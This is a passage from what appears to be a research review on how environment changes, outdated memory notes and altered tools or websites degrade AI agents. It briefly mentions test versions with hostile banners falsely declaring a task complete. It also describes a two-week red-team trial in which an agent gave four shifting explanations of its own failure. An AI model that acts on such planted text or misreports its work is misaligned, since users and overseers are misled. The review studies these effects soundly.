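The neutral text didn't itself improve accuracy. The gain came from the correct note, which the comparison runs didn't have. What matters is the gap of 48 points between the first row and the third. The amount of text was the same, so length can't explain the harm. Repetition can't either, because repeated correct notes did no damage. (For the outdated notes in varied wording, the uncertainty range includes zero.)

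These results come from 40 scenarios, a very small model and a large number of copies (32) of one wrong note. In the main experiment, which used a single copy, the same model scored 24 points higher than with no notes because the correct note outweighed the wrong one. The outdated notes had little effect on the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, even at 32 copies. On two sets of questions adapted from existing benchmarks, the notes did no significant net harm to any model.

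However, the larger models were less robust than this suggests. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct note and left only the outdated ones, the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 85% to 10% and that of the 8-billion-parameter model from 84% to 6%. Both could have found the answer in the evidence, but they had apparently been comparing the two notes with each other and not with the list. An agent that resumes work after a silent change also has an old note and no new one. Frontier models may well do better, but this experiment didn't include them.

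*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) used larger models and a task in which a mistake is fatal. The agent crosses a grid of 64 squares, some of which are holes in the ice. It has a note about each square, but about nine squares have changed since the notes were written. It can also see the whole current grid as text. The table shows how often the agent fell into a hole.

| Model | No notes | All notes | Notes after a check |
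|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |

In the check, the model compared its notes, ten at a time, with the current grid, and the software deleted those that the model marked as outdated. When the researchers instead had the software delete all the outdated notes and no others, GPT-4o's success rate was 18 to 24 percentage points higher than when it kept all its notes, depending on how the grid changed. The outdated notes, rather than notes in general, had therefore lowered its success rate.

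GPT-4o could identify the wrong notes when asked about ten at a time, but without this check it walked into holes that it could see. Its fatal runs with unchecked notes lasted 8.5 steps, compared with 14.5 for successful ones, which is consistent with an agent heading straight for a square marked safe in its notes. Asking about all 64 notes at once helped much less than checking them in batches, and GPT-4o still fell into a hole in 66.0% of those runs.

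Noticing wasn't always enough, though. Some agents stepped into a new hole after the software had already deleted the wrong note about it.

Agents could do well without notes here because the grid showed them everything they needed. The experiment fairly tests how much outdated notes can hurt, but not whether an agent should keep notes. In the applications that Huang and colleagues built, where information takes a lot of effort to find, agents without notes did far worse.

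### Testing notes by acting on them

An agent that can't see its whole environment can test a note only by acting. *GLOVE* presents a program that does this by comparing the result of each action with the stored results of the same action in the same situation. If the results conflict, the program repeats the action to find out what happens now, then replaces the old records with the new results. The table shows success rates for GPT-4o over 20 rounds in the simulated shop, where the changes alter what product descriptions mean.

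| Agent | Before any change | After the first change | After the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 15% | 5% | 0% |
| Memory | 85% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory with checking | 85% | 85% | 95% |

After the changes, the score of the agent with memory fell from 85% to zero, and the agent without memory did hardly any better. The records had stopped being useful, but the scores are too close to zero to tell whether outdated records also misled the agent. In another test, in which the agent drives a simulated car up a hill, changes in the physics did little damage. The agent with memory still succeeded in 100% and then 90% of its rounds, against 75% and 55% for the agent without.

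Repeating actions uses up steps, so the researchers also ran a comparison that gave each method 310 steps after the changes. This test used Qwen3-30B on a grid of ice and holes. The checking agent succeeded 31 times, although it used 30 steps on checks. An agent that always replaced an old record with the latest result succeeded 16 times, and the best of the six alternatives succeeded 18 times.

Replacing old records with new ones failed because an outdated record kept the agent from trying the move that would have corrected it. After the first change, moving down from a certain square led into a hole, and the agent recorded this. After the second change, moving down was safe again, but the agent didn't move down once in 381 moves, so it never saw evidence that the record was wrong.

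Checking by repetition works only for actions that are safe to repeat, unlike sending a payment. For unsafe actions, the researchers tested a version that sets a doubtful record aside until the situation comes up again. It recovered from the two changes by the 32nd and 54th rounds, while the version that repeats actions recovered by the 26th and 45th.

### Tools and stored procedures

Agents call tools by following a written description of each tool's name, purpose and inputs, and developers revise these descriptions. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) measured how three kinds of revision affect the model Qwen3.5-9B on 300 dialogues.

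| What changed | Loss of accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The description's wording, including examples with old field names | 1.3 |
| Names and order of the inputs | 0.7 |
| One similar tool added | 4.7 |
| All of these | 5.0 |

The first two losses were four and two dialogues, so they could easily be due to chance. Adding a tool caused most of the losses, but it didn't make anything the agent knew out of date. Each dialogue originally offered a single tool, so adding another forced the model to choose between them. The model also saw only the revised description and had never used the earlier one. The test therefore mainly shows whether the new interface is harder to use. Renaming an input might cause many more failures for an agent that has saved a working command in the old format.

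A simple program that compares each call with the current description flagged 20 of the 22 calls that were right before the revision but wrong after it. In a second set of 200 tasks with stronger revisions, it flagged all 45 such calls.

The model needed more information to fix its calls. On the dialogues, a second attempt raised accuracy only from 71.3% to 72.7%. Accuracy reached 75.3% when the model was told that its call was invalid and given a list of the available tools, and 81.3% when it was given the specific errors. But the model had scored only about 76% with the original descriptions, so some of this gain came from correcting mistakes unrelated to the revision.

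Agents also store skills, which are written procedures for jobs such as deploying a service. A skill can name a software version, a web address or a setting that later changes. In *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 107 real changes from public software registries and changelogs, and added 174 changes generated by a language model and 599 controls in which nothing relevant had changed. Their benchmark tests whether monitoring software can detect that a skill needs updating, but does not measure how often agents fail when they use an outdated one.

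The main difficulty is telling which changes matter. A monitor that checked every version number and address raised false alarms 40% of the time, because many of these appear only in comments or examples. The researchers' own monitor, which first picks out the details the procedure depends on, raised no false alarms on the 599 controls and, with the best language model they tried, caught 76% of known changes.

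In one attempt, a model repaired 10% of the skills when given only the fact that a skill was out of date, and 78% when also given the detail that had failed. A repair counted as successful if the new value appeared in the text and the old one was gone, so the repaired skills might still not work. Similarly, in the command-line experiments by Singh and colleagues, agents recovered most of their lost success once they had exact information about what had changed.

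The changes in these experiments were invented rather than sampled from real ones. Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared their revisions with 11 entries in the changelogs of Notion and Stripe and found that six matched directly and three were close, but they state that this doesn't establish the distribution of real changes. Other designers chose changes for their effects. In *ClawMark*, each silent change has at least one check that depends on it, and Huang and colleagues selected changes that would make an agent's notes wrong. Most changes in a real office probably don't affect anything that a given agent has saved.

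The 107 real changes show what kinds of change occur but not how often a given skill stops working. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to follow a fixed set of skills and record when each one broke. Fan and colleagues ran their monitor on 49 real skills under live conditions and found that 86% of its alarms were correct, but that figure doesn't show what share of the skills had gone out of date.

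## Tests of web agents on live and altered websites

Websites change on their own, so tests on them might show how much real change harms agents. Researchers test web agents, which use sites through a browser, on frozen copies of sites, live sites, or several controlled versions of the same site.

| Design | Change between runs | Change during a run |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | none | only what the agent does |
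| Live site | real, but nobody controls it | real, but usually nobody records it |
| Controlled versions | the experimenter chooses it | usually none |

*Mind2Web* (2023) stores snapshots of the pages that people visited while completing tasks, and an agent has to pick the same actions as they did. It leaves pages that change during interaction to future work. Other frozen copies, such as those in WebArena, are working imitations of Reddit, GitLab, an online shop and other sites, which the agent can explore.

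### Shortcuts on sites that never change

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *AI Agents That Matter* that WebArena "does not model drift", meaning the changes that developers make to a site over months or years. The leading agent at the time, STeP, solved 35.8% of the tasks, over ten percentage points more than the next best, partly by using fixed rules. For example, to open someone's profile on the Reddit clone, it added "/user/" and the person's name to the web address. This rule would stop working if the site reorganised its addresses, which never happens in WebArena.

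Kapoor and colleagues add that an agent may use such rules dozens of times in one task, so small chances of failure compound. Failures compound this way across different rules, but a new address format would break every use of the same rule at once. Kapoor and colleagues did not run STeP on an altered site, so how much its performance would drop is unknown.

Even on a frozen copy of a website, runs can start under different conditions. WebArena's Reddit clone limits how often an agent can post, so posting tasks fail more often when researchers run them one after another. The agent's own earlier posts cause these failures, so they don't count as environment drift.

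### How quickly web tasks expire

On live sites, tasks go out of date. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) checked 780 tasks from Mind2Web about a year after its release and found that 96 (12%) were no longer possible on the real sites. They discarded another 142 that were ambiguous or hard to score and turned the remaining 542 into a live test called Mind2Web-Live. Over the next three months, 7 more tasks expired and the recorded route changed for 11.

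These figures give a rough estimate of how often a site changes enough during a run to make the task impossible. If 12% of tasks expire in a year at a constant rate, the chance that a given task expires during an eight-hour run is about 1 in 8,000. But Pan and colleagues left out tasks with specific dates or times. Prices and stock can also change many times a day, which could ruin a run even if the task remains possible.

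Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, checked 650 Mind2Web tasks about a year later and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated recorded route. A task with an outdated route may still be possible, so the much higher figure doesn't show that sites had started changing faster.

Designers have found several ways to slow this decay. *CAP* (2026), a live test on 108 sites, avoids fixed dates and exact values, accepts more than one answer, and leaves only about a week between writing the tasks and running the agents. Its developers still expect scores to drift. In *WebLists* (Bohra, Saroyan and colleagues, 2025), agents extract lists such as a company's job openings, and a script collects the correct list just before each test. This keeps the answers current, though a site redesign could break the script.

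*LiveWeb-IE* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has 342 queries across 15 live websites. The queries cover facts that are unlikely to change, such as the result of the 2022 World Cup final, on pages whose layout may change. This makes a lower score less likely to come from an outdated answer key, but the test leaves out changing facts, which are the ones that would mislead an agent during a run.

### Live scores against recorded ones

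Pan and colleagues ran three agents on the same 40 tasks, once on Mind2Web's recorded pages and once on the live sites. Mind2Web's developers had trained one of the agents, MindAct, on the recordings.

| Agent | Recorded pages | Live sites | Recorded, one error allowed | Live, one error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindAct | 10.0% | 7.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.5% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 17.5% |
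| GPT-4 | 5.0% | 10.0% | 22.5% | 25.0% |

They conclude that MindAct's training didn't carry over well to the web a year later. That may be right, but the scoring also changed. On the recorded pages, an agent had to match every action that a person had taken. On the live sites, it could take any route as long as it reached certain milestones, such as a filtered list of films. MindAct had learned to imitate the recorded routes, so the first method favoured it. The other two agents did better on the live sites, presumably because they could take any route and not because the sites had changed. Each task is worth 2.5 points, so MindAct's drop under strict scoring is a single task.

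Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web, a live test with 300 tasks on 136 sites. Developers had been reporting success rates of nearly 90% on WebVoyager, an older live test. OpenAI's Operator succeeded in 61% of tasks on Online-Mind2Web, as judged by people. Only Operator and Claude Computer Use 3.7 beat SeeAct, a simple agent from early 2024.

Xue and colleagues attribute this gap to easier tasks, shortcuts and unreliable automatic grading in WebVoyager. To test for shortcuts, they wrote a program that only searches Google and opens one of the results. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. The difference between frozen and live sites can't explain the gap, because both tests use live sites.

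The program's success rate also fell with task length, from nearly 50% on tasks that take a person up to five steps to about 3% on those that take eleven or more. The program never operates a site after opening it, so this fall mainly reflects that longer tasks more often need more than a search.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 22 later evaluations on Online-Mind2Web, the best of which used GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold and scored 42.3%. Operator had earlier scored 61%, but because the agents differ, the lower score isn't evidence that the web had become harder. Published scores also don't all cover the same tasks. *SkillWeaver* (2025) used only 57 of the 300 tasks, on four sites, and Xue and colleagues plan to replace tasks as they expire. All these scores date from 2025 and are a poor guide to how well current agents perform.

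### What else lowers a live score

*WebFovea* (2026) reports the best result its agent achieved in any run on each of 100 live tasks. The agent answered about 55 correctly. In 13 tasks, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 20 years instead of 100. Sixteen tasks were on sites that the researchers' network couldn't reach. Some tasks belong to more than one group, but many of the agent's apparent failures had other causes than the agent itself.

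If a website changes after researchers write the reference answer, a test can mark an agent wrong for correctly reporting the new value. Counting such a failure as harm from drift would blame the agent for an error in the test.

Blocked access can also look like drift, although a block that the agent's own behaviour triggers isn't drift. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary sometimes refuse visitors that seem automated or show them CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep programs out, and that evaluators have no standard way to score this. An agent that is blocked on 16 of 100 tasks and completes 55 of the rest scores 55% if the blocked tasks count as failures and 65% if the evaluator drops them.

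The agent's apparent location also matters. Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 from three countries with the same browser and operating system. It completed 16.5% of the tasks when run from the United States, 21.2% from Singapore and 8.7% from the United Kingdom. The researchers don't explain the difference, but sites often show different pages or consent notices to visitors from different countries.

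Grading adds further error. Xue and colleagues' automatic grader matches human judgments about 85% of the time, and the success rates it produces differ from human-graded ones by an average of 3.8 percentage points, which could hide a small effect of drift.

### The same sites in six designs

*TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) argues that researchers can't study the effects of change systematically on the live web, because real sites change slowly, unpredictably and outside their control. A redesign may also come with new content, so a lower score wouldn't show which of the two caused it.

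Ishmam and Marino instead built an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six versions. The articles come from Simple English Wikipedia and Wikinews, and the roughly 1.18 million products come from Amazon. They based the designs on old pages saved by the Internet Archive and an online museum of web design. Versions 1 and 2 imitate the early web, with features such as a search box at the bottom of the page or long articles without a table of contents. Version 5 imitates current sites, with icons in place of some text buttons and pop-up advertisements in the shop. Versions 3 and 4 imitate sites from the years in between, and version 6 has a mostly minimal design.

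The 231 goals and the underlying data are the same in every version, but the steps needed to reach a goal can differ. Programs check the answers. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs of the goals that Ishmam and Marino kept for testing. People completed 97.1% of these goals in every version.

| Agent and what it receives | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
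| Qwen-3 VL 8B, page code | 27.8 | 23.3 | 22.6 | 24.6 | 20.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen-3 VL 8B, screenshot with numbered items | 2.6 | 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.4 | 14.2 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-3 12B, screenshot with numbered items | 7.4 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 14.8 | 9.7 | 14.5 |
| Qwen-3 4B, text outline, no extra training | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
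| Qwen-3 4B, trained on version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B, trained on versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

The first two rows are for the same model. Its success rate varied by 7.4 points across versions when it read the page code and by 18.8 points when it relied on marked screenshots. Ishmam and Marino suggest that a site's appearance changes more between periods than its code does.

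Training on a single version could make an agent worse on the others. After training on version 1, Qwen-3 4B completed 9.7% of the tasks on version 5, about half as many as without the training. It seems to have relied on habits that no longer worked, as an agent can when it relies on outdated notes. Ishmam and Marino add that agents fail more often as the amount of change increases, and the falling scores from version 1 to version 5 support this. However, Llama-3.1 8B, trained in the same way, did almost as well on version 4 (17.8%) as on version 1 (18.1%).

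The training itself caused some of the harm. The thinking variant of Qwen-3 4B fell from 29.1% to 14.6% on version 1 after training on that same version, so outdated knowledge can't explain the drop.

Training on five versions worked much better, even on version 6, which the agent had never seen. But five versions also provide about five times as many examples, and Ishmam and Marino found that more examples improved their training method's results. The variety of designs may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

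The models are small and failed most tasks on every version. The best, after training on all six versions, averaged 37.7%. The versions also cover decades of web design, but an agent that returns to a site after a month usually finds a much smaller change. The sites change only between runs, except for the pop-ups, whose effect Ishmam and Marino don't measure separately.

### New layouts, old facts

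Yang and colleagues compared real web pages saved in the early 2010s with the same pages in November 2025, keeping only those on which the right answer was still there and unchanged. Language models then wrote rules for extracting the answers. The score, F1, combines the share of extracted values that are right with the share of right values that the rules find.

With GPT-4o, three methods that read the page code lost an average of 15.1 points on the newer pages, compared with 8.2 for a method that looks at the page as a person would. With Qwen-2.5-72B, the losses were 17.5 and 8.6 points. GPT-4o's rules rarely returned wrong values on either set of pages, but they missed more of the correct values on the newer set.

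Each method generated new rules for the newer pages, so no rule was out of date. The drop in performance must come from the newer pages being harder to read. In the terms of Pakdamansavoji's robot experiments, this would be an effect of the changed world. Performance would probably drop far more for a company that kept using rules from 2012.

Agents that looked at the page held up better here, while in TimeWarp the agents that read code or text were steadier. The tests used different tasks, models and pages. Real page code has become much more complicated since the early 2010s, whereas Ishmam and Marino wrote fairly simple code for their sites. Neither kind of input seems to protect agents against redesigns in general.

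In *OpenApps*, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (2025) varied both the design and content of apps. They built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, and set 15 short tasks, such as adding milk to a to-do list. Seven agents attempted the tasks more than 10,000 times in total, under eight variations that included a dark theme, a hard-to-read font, German text, and long or misleading descriptions.

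Kimi-VL's average success rate ranged from 4% to 63% depending on the version of the website. Claude 4 Sonnet successfully sent a message in 75% of runs on one version and 20% on another. For three of the agents, results varied more than twice as much across versions as within one version, so testing on a single fixed version would make these agents look much more reliable than they are.

These ranges compare the best of several versions with the worst, so a typical redesign should matter less. Some versions contained hostile text, such as a banner stating that the task was complete. Kimi-VL did worst on versions with hostile text or in German, neither of which is an ordinary site update. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) notes that the apps are also much simpler than commercial ones. Still, the tasks take only a few steps, so an unfamiliar environment can cause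 many failures even when there is little time for drift or for errors to build up.

### Network and server faults

Unlike these controlled versions, *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) interrupts an agent while it works. It uses a program that sits between the agent and the website and can delay or replace a page. The agent and the site stay the same, so the researchers could run existing tests with and without faults on identical tasks.

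REAL is a set of copies of commercial sites. All the agents used GPT-4o. In a network error, the page shows an error message after ten seconds. In a server error, the agent receives the code for an internal failure. Reloading the page is the right response to both, and in some runs Kara and colleagues told the agents to do so.

| Condition | WebArena (660 tasks) | REAL (112 tasks) | WebVoyager (643 live tasks) |
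|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2% |
| Network error, told to reload | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Server error, told to reload | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41% |

Network errors removed between 70% and 95% of successes. On WebArena, agents took an average of 12.6 steps without faults and 3.2 after a network error, because many of them declared the task impossible and stopped. (For WebVoyager's server errors, the paper's text gives a much smaller benefit from the instruction than its table does, so that gain is uncertain.)

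A third fault delayed the scripts that make buttons and images work. It hurt agents' performance on the two sets of copied sites but had almost no effect on WebVoyager, whose live pages load so many scripts that delaying five of them made little difference. How much performance drops therefore depends on how the experimenter introduces the fault as well as on the agent.

A failed connection is a random fault, not drift, so an agent trained to reload whenever something fails could do well here and still get stuck when a page has moved. Failed connections and moved pages would both lower the score on a live site relative to a frozen copy, so comparing the two scores would not distinguish them.

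Of the results here, the WebVoyager column comes closest to a matched experiment on live websites. Researchers can't stop a live site from changing, but they can add a disturbance to some runs and not others.

### Recording change during a live run

To measure drift on live sites, researchers would need to save what the agent saw at each step, what the page looked like when the agent's action arrived, and the time of both. The NightWatch study did something similar on desktop computers. Few web evaluations save this information, although the software from Pan and colleagues can produce detailed logs, including signs that a site has blocked the agent.

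The two pages may differ because of an outside change, because of something the agent did, or because the site shows slightly different pages each time. A second browser that opens the same page at the same moments but does nothing else could help tell these causes apart. If a price changes in both browsers, the agent probably didn't cause it. If the two browsers show different pages from the start, the site is probably personalising them.

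The log would also need to record which facts the agent relied on, since most changes on a page don't matter to the task. Server errors, CAPTCHAs and timeouts need their own labels. *WebFovea* suggests saving a dated screenshot with each answer as evidence. If researchers ran Bohra and colleagues' scripts both before and after the agent, any difference between the two resulting lists would show that the correct answer had changed during the run.

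Even a complete log can't show that a failed run would have succeeded without the change. To test this, researchers could use the idle-time comparison from the failure model and, on randomly chosen runs, make the agent wait between reading a page and acting on it. They would need to stop the site from logging out idle visitors, because the wait itself would cause the logout.

The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. Suppose the agent succeeds 60% of the time without waiting, and drift ends runs at the made-up rate used earlier, 0.05 per hour. A one-hour wait would lower success only to 57%, and detecting that drop reliably would take more than 4,000 runs with the wait and as many without it. A ten-hour wait would lower success to 36%, and detecting that would take about 70 runs of each kind.

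## Failure labels and reports from real use

Paired runs on live websites would take thousands of attempts. Reading the runs that have already failed and labeling what went wrong in each takes much less effort. This method also works for agents doing real jobs, where nobody can hold the environment fixed for comparison.

### Seven labels for failed runs

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON to find out where agents break down as tasks get longer, and why. It contains more than 700 tasks in four domains: websites, a command line, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed, and a language model acting as judge sorted the failures into seven categories:

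- Environment: something in the environment disrupts the agent, or the agent misjudges the environment's state.
- Instruction: the instruction is unclear, or the agent misses part of it.
- False assumption: the agent takes something for granted without checking.
- Planning error: the agent chooses the wrong steps, the wrong order or the wrong action.
- Catastrophic forgetting: the agent ignores an earlier constraint or finding that it still needs.
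- History error accumulation: an early mistake spreads to later steps.
- Memory limitation: the agent can't retain or retrieve all the information it needs.

To check the labels, two experts independently labelled 40 failed runs, and Wang and colleagues also compared the judge with one human on 40 runs. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

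Kappa was 0.61 between the two experts and 0.84 between the judge and the human. If we assume for illustration that chance alone would produce 40% agreement, the experts agreed on about 31 of the 40 runs, and the judge and the human on about 36. The judge agreed with one person better than two people agreed with each other, which is a little odd. It may have picked up that person's way of reading the runs. At the rate the judge later found, 40 runs would contain only about six environment failures, too few to test that category by itself.

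| Domain | Runs | Success rate | Planning errors, share of failures | Environment, share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 24.1% | 74.9% | 11.3% |
| Command line | 2,146 | 40.3% | 36.7% | 17.3% |
| Databases | 84 | 36.9% | 79.3% | at most 13% |
| Robot arms | 135 | 42.2% | 94.9% | at most 5% |

Across all four domains, the environment label covers roughly one failure in seven. The smaller differences in these data aren't very reliable. On the command line, instruction errors make up 25.9% of all failures but only 23.4% of Claude's and at most 17.7% of GPT's, and the combined share can't be higher than both models' shares. The paper also calls the two models GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in its text but GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under one figure.

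### What the environment label covers

Wang and colleagues illustrate the environment category with one example from each domain, and only the database example, in which someone renames columns, is clearly environment drift. In the web example, an agent acts before a slow page has finished loading. In the command-line example, a command fails for lack of permission, and the agent carries on as if it had worked. In the robot example, the robot keeps dropping a block because its gripper fails. Looking again would help in several of these cases, but the web and command-line failures can happen without any change outside the agent's own actions, and the gripper failure is random.

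The two models' results also suggest that the label mostly measures something other than outside change. On the command line, the judge applied it to 44.3% of Claude's failures and at most 17.7% of GPT's. Both models worked in the same kind of sandbox, so they should have encountered outside changes about equally often. GPT may have failed for other reasons before a change could matter, but Wang and colleagues attribute Claude's high share to its sensitivity to command-line feedback.

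Some example traces raise doubts about the other labels too. In three of them, an agent doing unrelated file work counts the files in the system folder /etc, and the annotations treat this as the agent losing track of its task. One of the three is labeled "history error accumulation". An agent is unlikely to count files in the same unrelated folder three times by chance. It seems more likely that the runs shared a cause, such as an example in the agent's instructions or another part of the task, which would not be visible from reading one trace at a time.

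### Why planning errors dominate

Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Planning errors were the largest category for both models, at 64.9% of GPT's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limitation was second for GPT, at 18.3%, but accounted for only 2.2% of Claude's failures, compared with 32.5% for the environment label. The conclusion about memory therefore holds for one of the two models at best. The published figures divide the labels by domain and by model but not by task length, so they can't show whether the mix of failures shifts as tasks grow.

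The design of the tests also favours planning errors. In the robot tasks, the model receives the positions of three cubes and writes out its whole plan as a series of movements and grasps, which the simulation then carries out. The model can't check the scene again, and the plan is the only thing it can get wrong, so one would expect nearly all the failures to be planning errors. The database agent similarly turns a question into a query against data that nobody else is editing. The web tasks use WebArena's frozen copies of websites, and the command-line tasks run in a sandbox. For the web and command-line tasks, Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved, which would have removed most tasks with an unstable environment.

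The robot results show that success falls as tasks get longer when nothing changes from outside. Across four levels of task length, GPT's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and 7%, and Claude's from 96% to 26%, 11% and 4%. But the benchmark has almost no outside change, so it can't show that outside change matters less than planning. We would expect its sandboxes to produce a small share of environment failures, however common such failures are in real offices.

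### From a label to a cause

Even a careful reader of a trace sees only what the agent did and observed. Suppose an agent reads a colleague's calendar at nine, the colleague adds a meeting at ten, and the agent books a clashing meeting at eleven. The trace contains the nine o'clock calendar and the booking but not the colleague's change, so a judge who also learns of the clash may well call it a planning error. The label can therefore miss failures caused by drift, and it can also include failures unrelated to drift.

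A short calculation shows how much this matters. Let *d* be the share of failures that would have been successes if the environment had stood still. Let *s* be the chance that the judge gives one of these failures the environment label, and *f* the chance that the judge gives it to any other failure. Then

label share = *ds* + (1 − *d*)*f*

and therefore

*d* = (label share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

For a label share of 14%, close to HORIZON's, some invented error rates give very different answers:

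| Drift failures given the label (*s*) | Other failures given the label (*f*) | Failures that drift really caused (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 14% |
| 40% | 0% | 35% |
| 60% | 5% | 16% |
| 60% | 14% | 0% |

The last row is probably closest to the truth for HORIZON, because its category is broad and its environments barely change. The second row might be closer for a shared office with many silent changes, even though the label share would be the same.

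Kappa doesn't help to choose between the rows, because two people who read the same trace and miss the same silent change still agree. To estimate *s* and *f*, researchers could give a judge failed runs from a matched experiment without revealing which runs contained a change. If 200 of 1,000 runs fail in a frozen environment and 300 of 1,000 fail in a changing one, the change added a net 100 failures. The researchers can compare that number with the number of environment labels, but they still couldn't tell which of the 300 failures the change caused.

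Labelling only failures also cannot show whether outside changes are more common in failed runs than in successful ones. If they occurred in 30% of failed runs, that would sound serious, but not if they also occurred in 30% of successful runs. HORIZON contains 1,137 successful runs that could provide this comparison, but Wang and colleagues labelled only the failures.

The labels are still useful. If an agent keeps issuing commands after the system has refused one, its developer should fix that, whether or not drift was involved. But it is a mistake to treat the number of failures in a category as the number that a stable environment would prevent.

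### Locked into an early guess

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use a different set of labels in *UltraHorizon*, a benchmark in which agents must discover hidden rules by experiment. In one environment, the agent explores a grid of 100 squares and works out how each of five symbols affects its score and energy. In another, it submits pairs of five-letter sequences and infers the five rules that transform them. In the third, it crosses imaginary organisms with three sets of genes to learn how they inherit traits. A standard run averages more than 60 tool calls, and a run at the heaviest setting more than 400.

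People outscored all five models tested. Luo and colleagues traced the agents' errors to two root causes. One is a lack of basic abilities, such as reasoning over long runs, using memory and calling tools. The other is "in-context locking", in which an agent fixes on an early pattern and keeps following it. They also found that the models' choice of words became more predictable as runs went on, apart from a slight rise in unpredictability near the end. That fits locking, though an agent that had learned the rules might also become more predictable.

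In-context locking occurs in a stable environment, although its name suggests a failure to keep up with change. The symbols have the same effects in every episode and the rules for the sequences never change, so an agent that locks onto its first guess was wrong from the start. If a symbol's effect changed halfway through, an agent that had guessed correctly and kept its guess would leave a very similar trace. Only a record of the environment itself could distinguish the two cases. Locking is therefore evidence that poor updating can cause failure without drift, much like the belief inertia that other researchers found in a simulated household.

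Luo and colleagues also tried to separate the length of a task from the difficulty of its reasoning by varying the number of symbols on the grid from one to five. Scores fell and tool calls rose as the number of symbols increased. But each symbol adds another rule to discover, so longer tasks also have more to get right, and the result can't be attributed to length alone.

Some agents stopped early, so the length of their runs doesn't explain their failures. When Luo and colleagues let the agents decide how long to experiment in the genetics task, DeepSeek-V3 made about 12 tool calls on average, compared with 71 when the number of experiments was fixed. Its score was slightly higher in the shorter runs, so stopping early doesn't seem to have caused its failure either.

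### METR's messy tasks

In its 2025 study of time horizons, METR rated the tasks instead of labelling failures. It gave each task one point for each of sixteen "messiness" factors that applied. These factors make real work harder than a tidy test, and they include irreversible mistakes, real-time coordination and a dynamic environment.

Agents did worse on messy tasks than the length of those tasks would predict. Each extra point of messiness went with a success rate about eight percentage points lower than expected. Agents had improved over time at a similar pace on the more and the less messy tasks, so messiness seemed to lower performance without stopping progress.

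The regression uses the total score, so it can't show what any one factor contributes, including a dynamic environment, the factor relevant to drift. Messy tasks also tend to differ from tidy ones in ways that nobody scored. METR notes that its tasks typically take place in environments that don't change much unless the agent acts on them, so the dynamic-environment factor varies very little. The average task scored only about 3 out of 16, and none scored above 8.

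Measuring task length by human working time further complicates the result. If a changing environment also slows people down, the task counts as longer, and part of the effect of the change is counted as an effect of length. The regression would then measure only how much more the change harms agents' performance than people's.

### Agents left running for two weeks

Reports from working agents describe real changes, but most are anecdotes about single cases. The most detailed report is the trial by Shapira and colleagues, who gave agents their own email accounts, chat access, files and command lines. The agents ran around the clock on OpenClaw, a free program for personal AI assistants, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The researchers wanted to show that serious failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often.

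Wang and colleagues match each of their seven categories to an incident they attribute to this trial. The trial's case studies do not include two of these incidents, the folder case and one in which an agent forgets, after hundreds of messages, that it must not answer outsiders. Neither should count as an observed failure.

A third incident did happen, but its label is doubtful. Wang and colleagues classify the collapse of a mail server as a memory limitation, saying that the agents had lost track of how much they had stored. According to Shapira and colleagues, a researcher sent more than ten emails in a row, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes, until the server stopped working. The agents did keep a growing file of their conversations with that researcher, but the attachments came from outside, so "environment" would fit at least as well.

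The clearest case of a silent change is in an appendix. A researcher complained that an agent called Ash kept replying that his emails were empty. By its own account, Ash then found that its automatic mail checker had last run more than ten hours earlier, which it had not noticed. This resembles drift, because something the agent relied on had stopped working without notice. But the cause is unclear, even from the researchers' records. An agent's explanation of its own failure is weak evidence, and Ash gave four in about forty minutes, blaming a synchronisation problem, then a failed login, then the stopped checker, and finally a mail program that hung. Shapira and colleagues add that scheduled tasks often failed to run during the trial because of faults in OpenClaw, some of which an upgrade fixed partway through.

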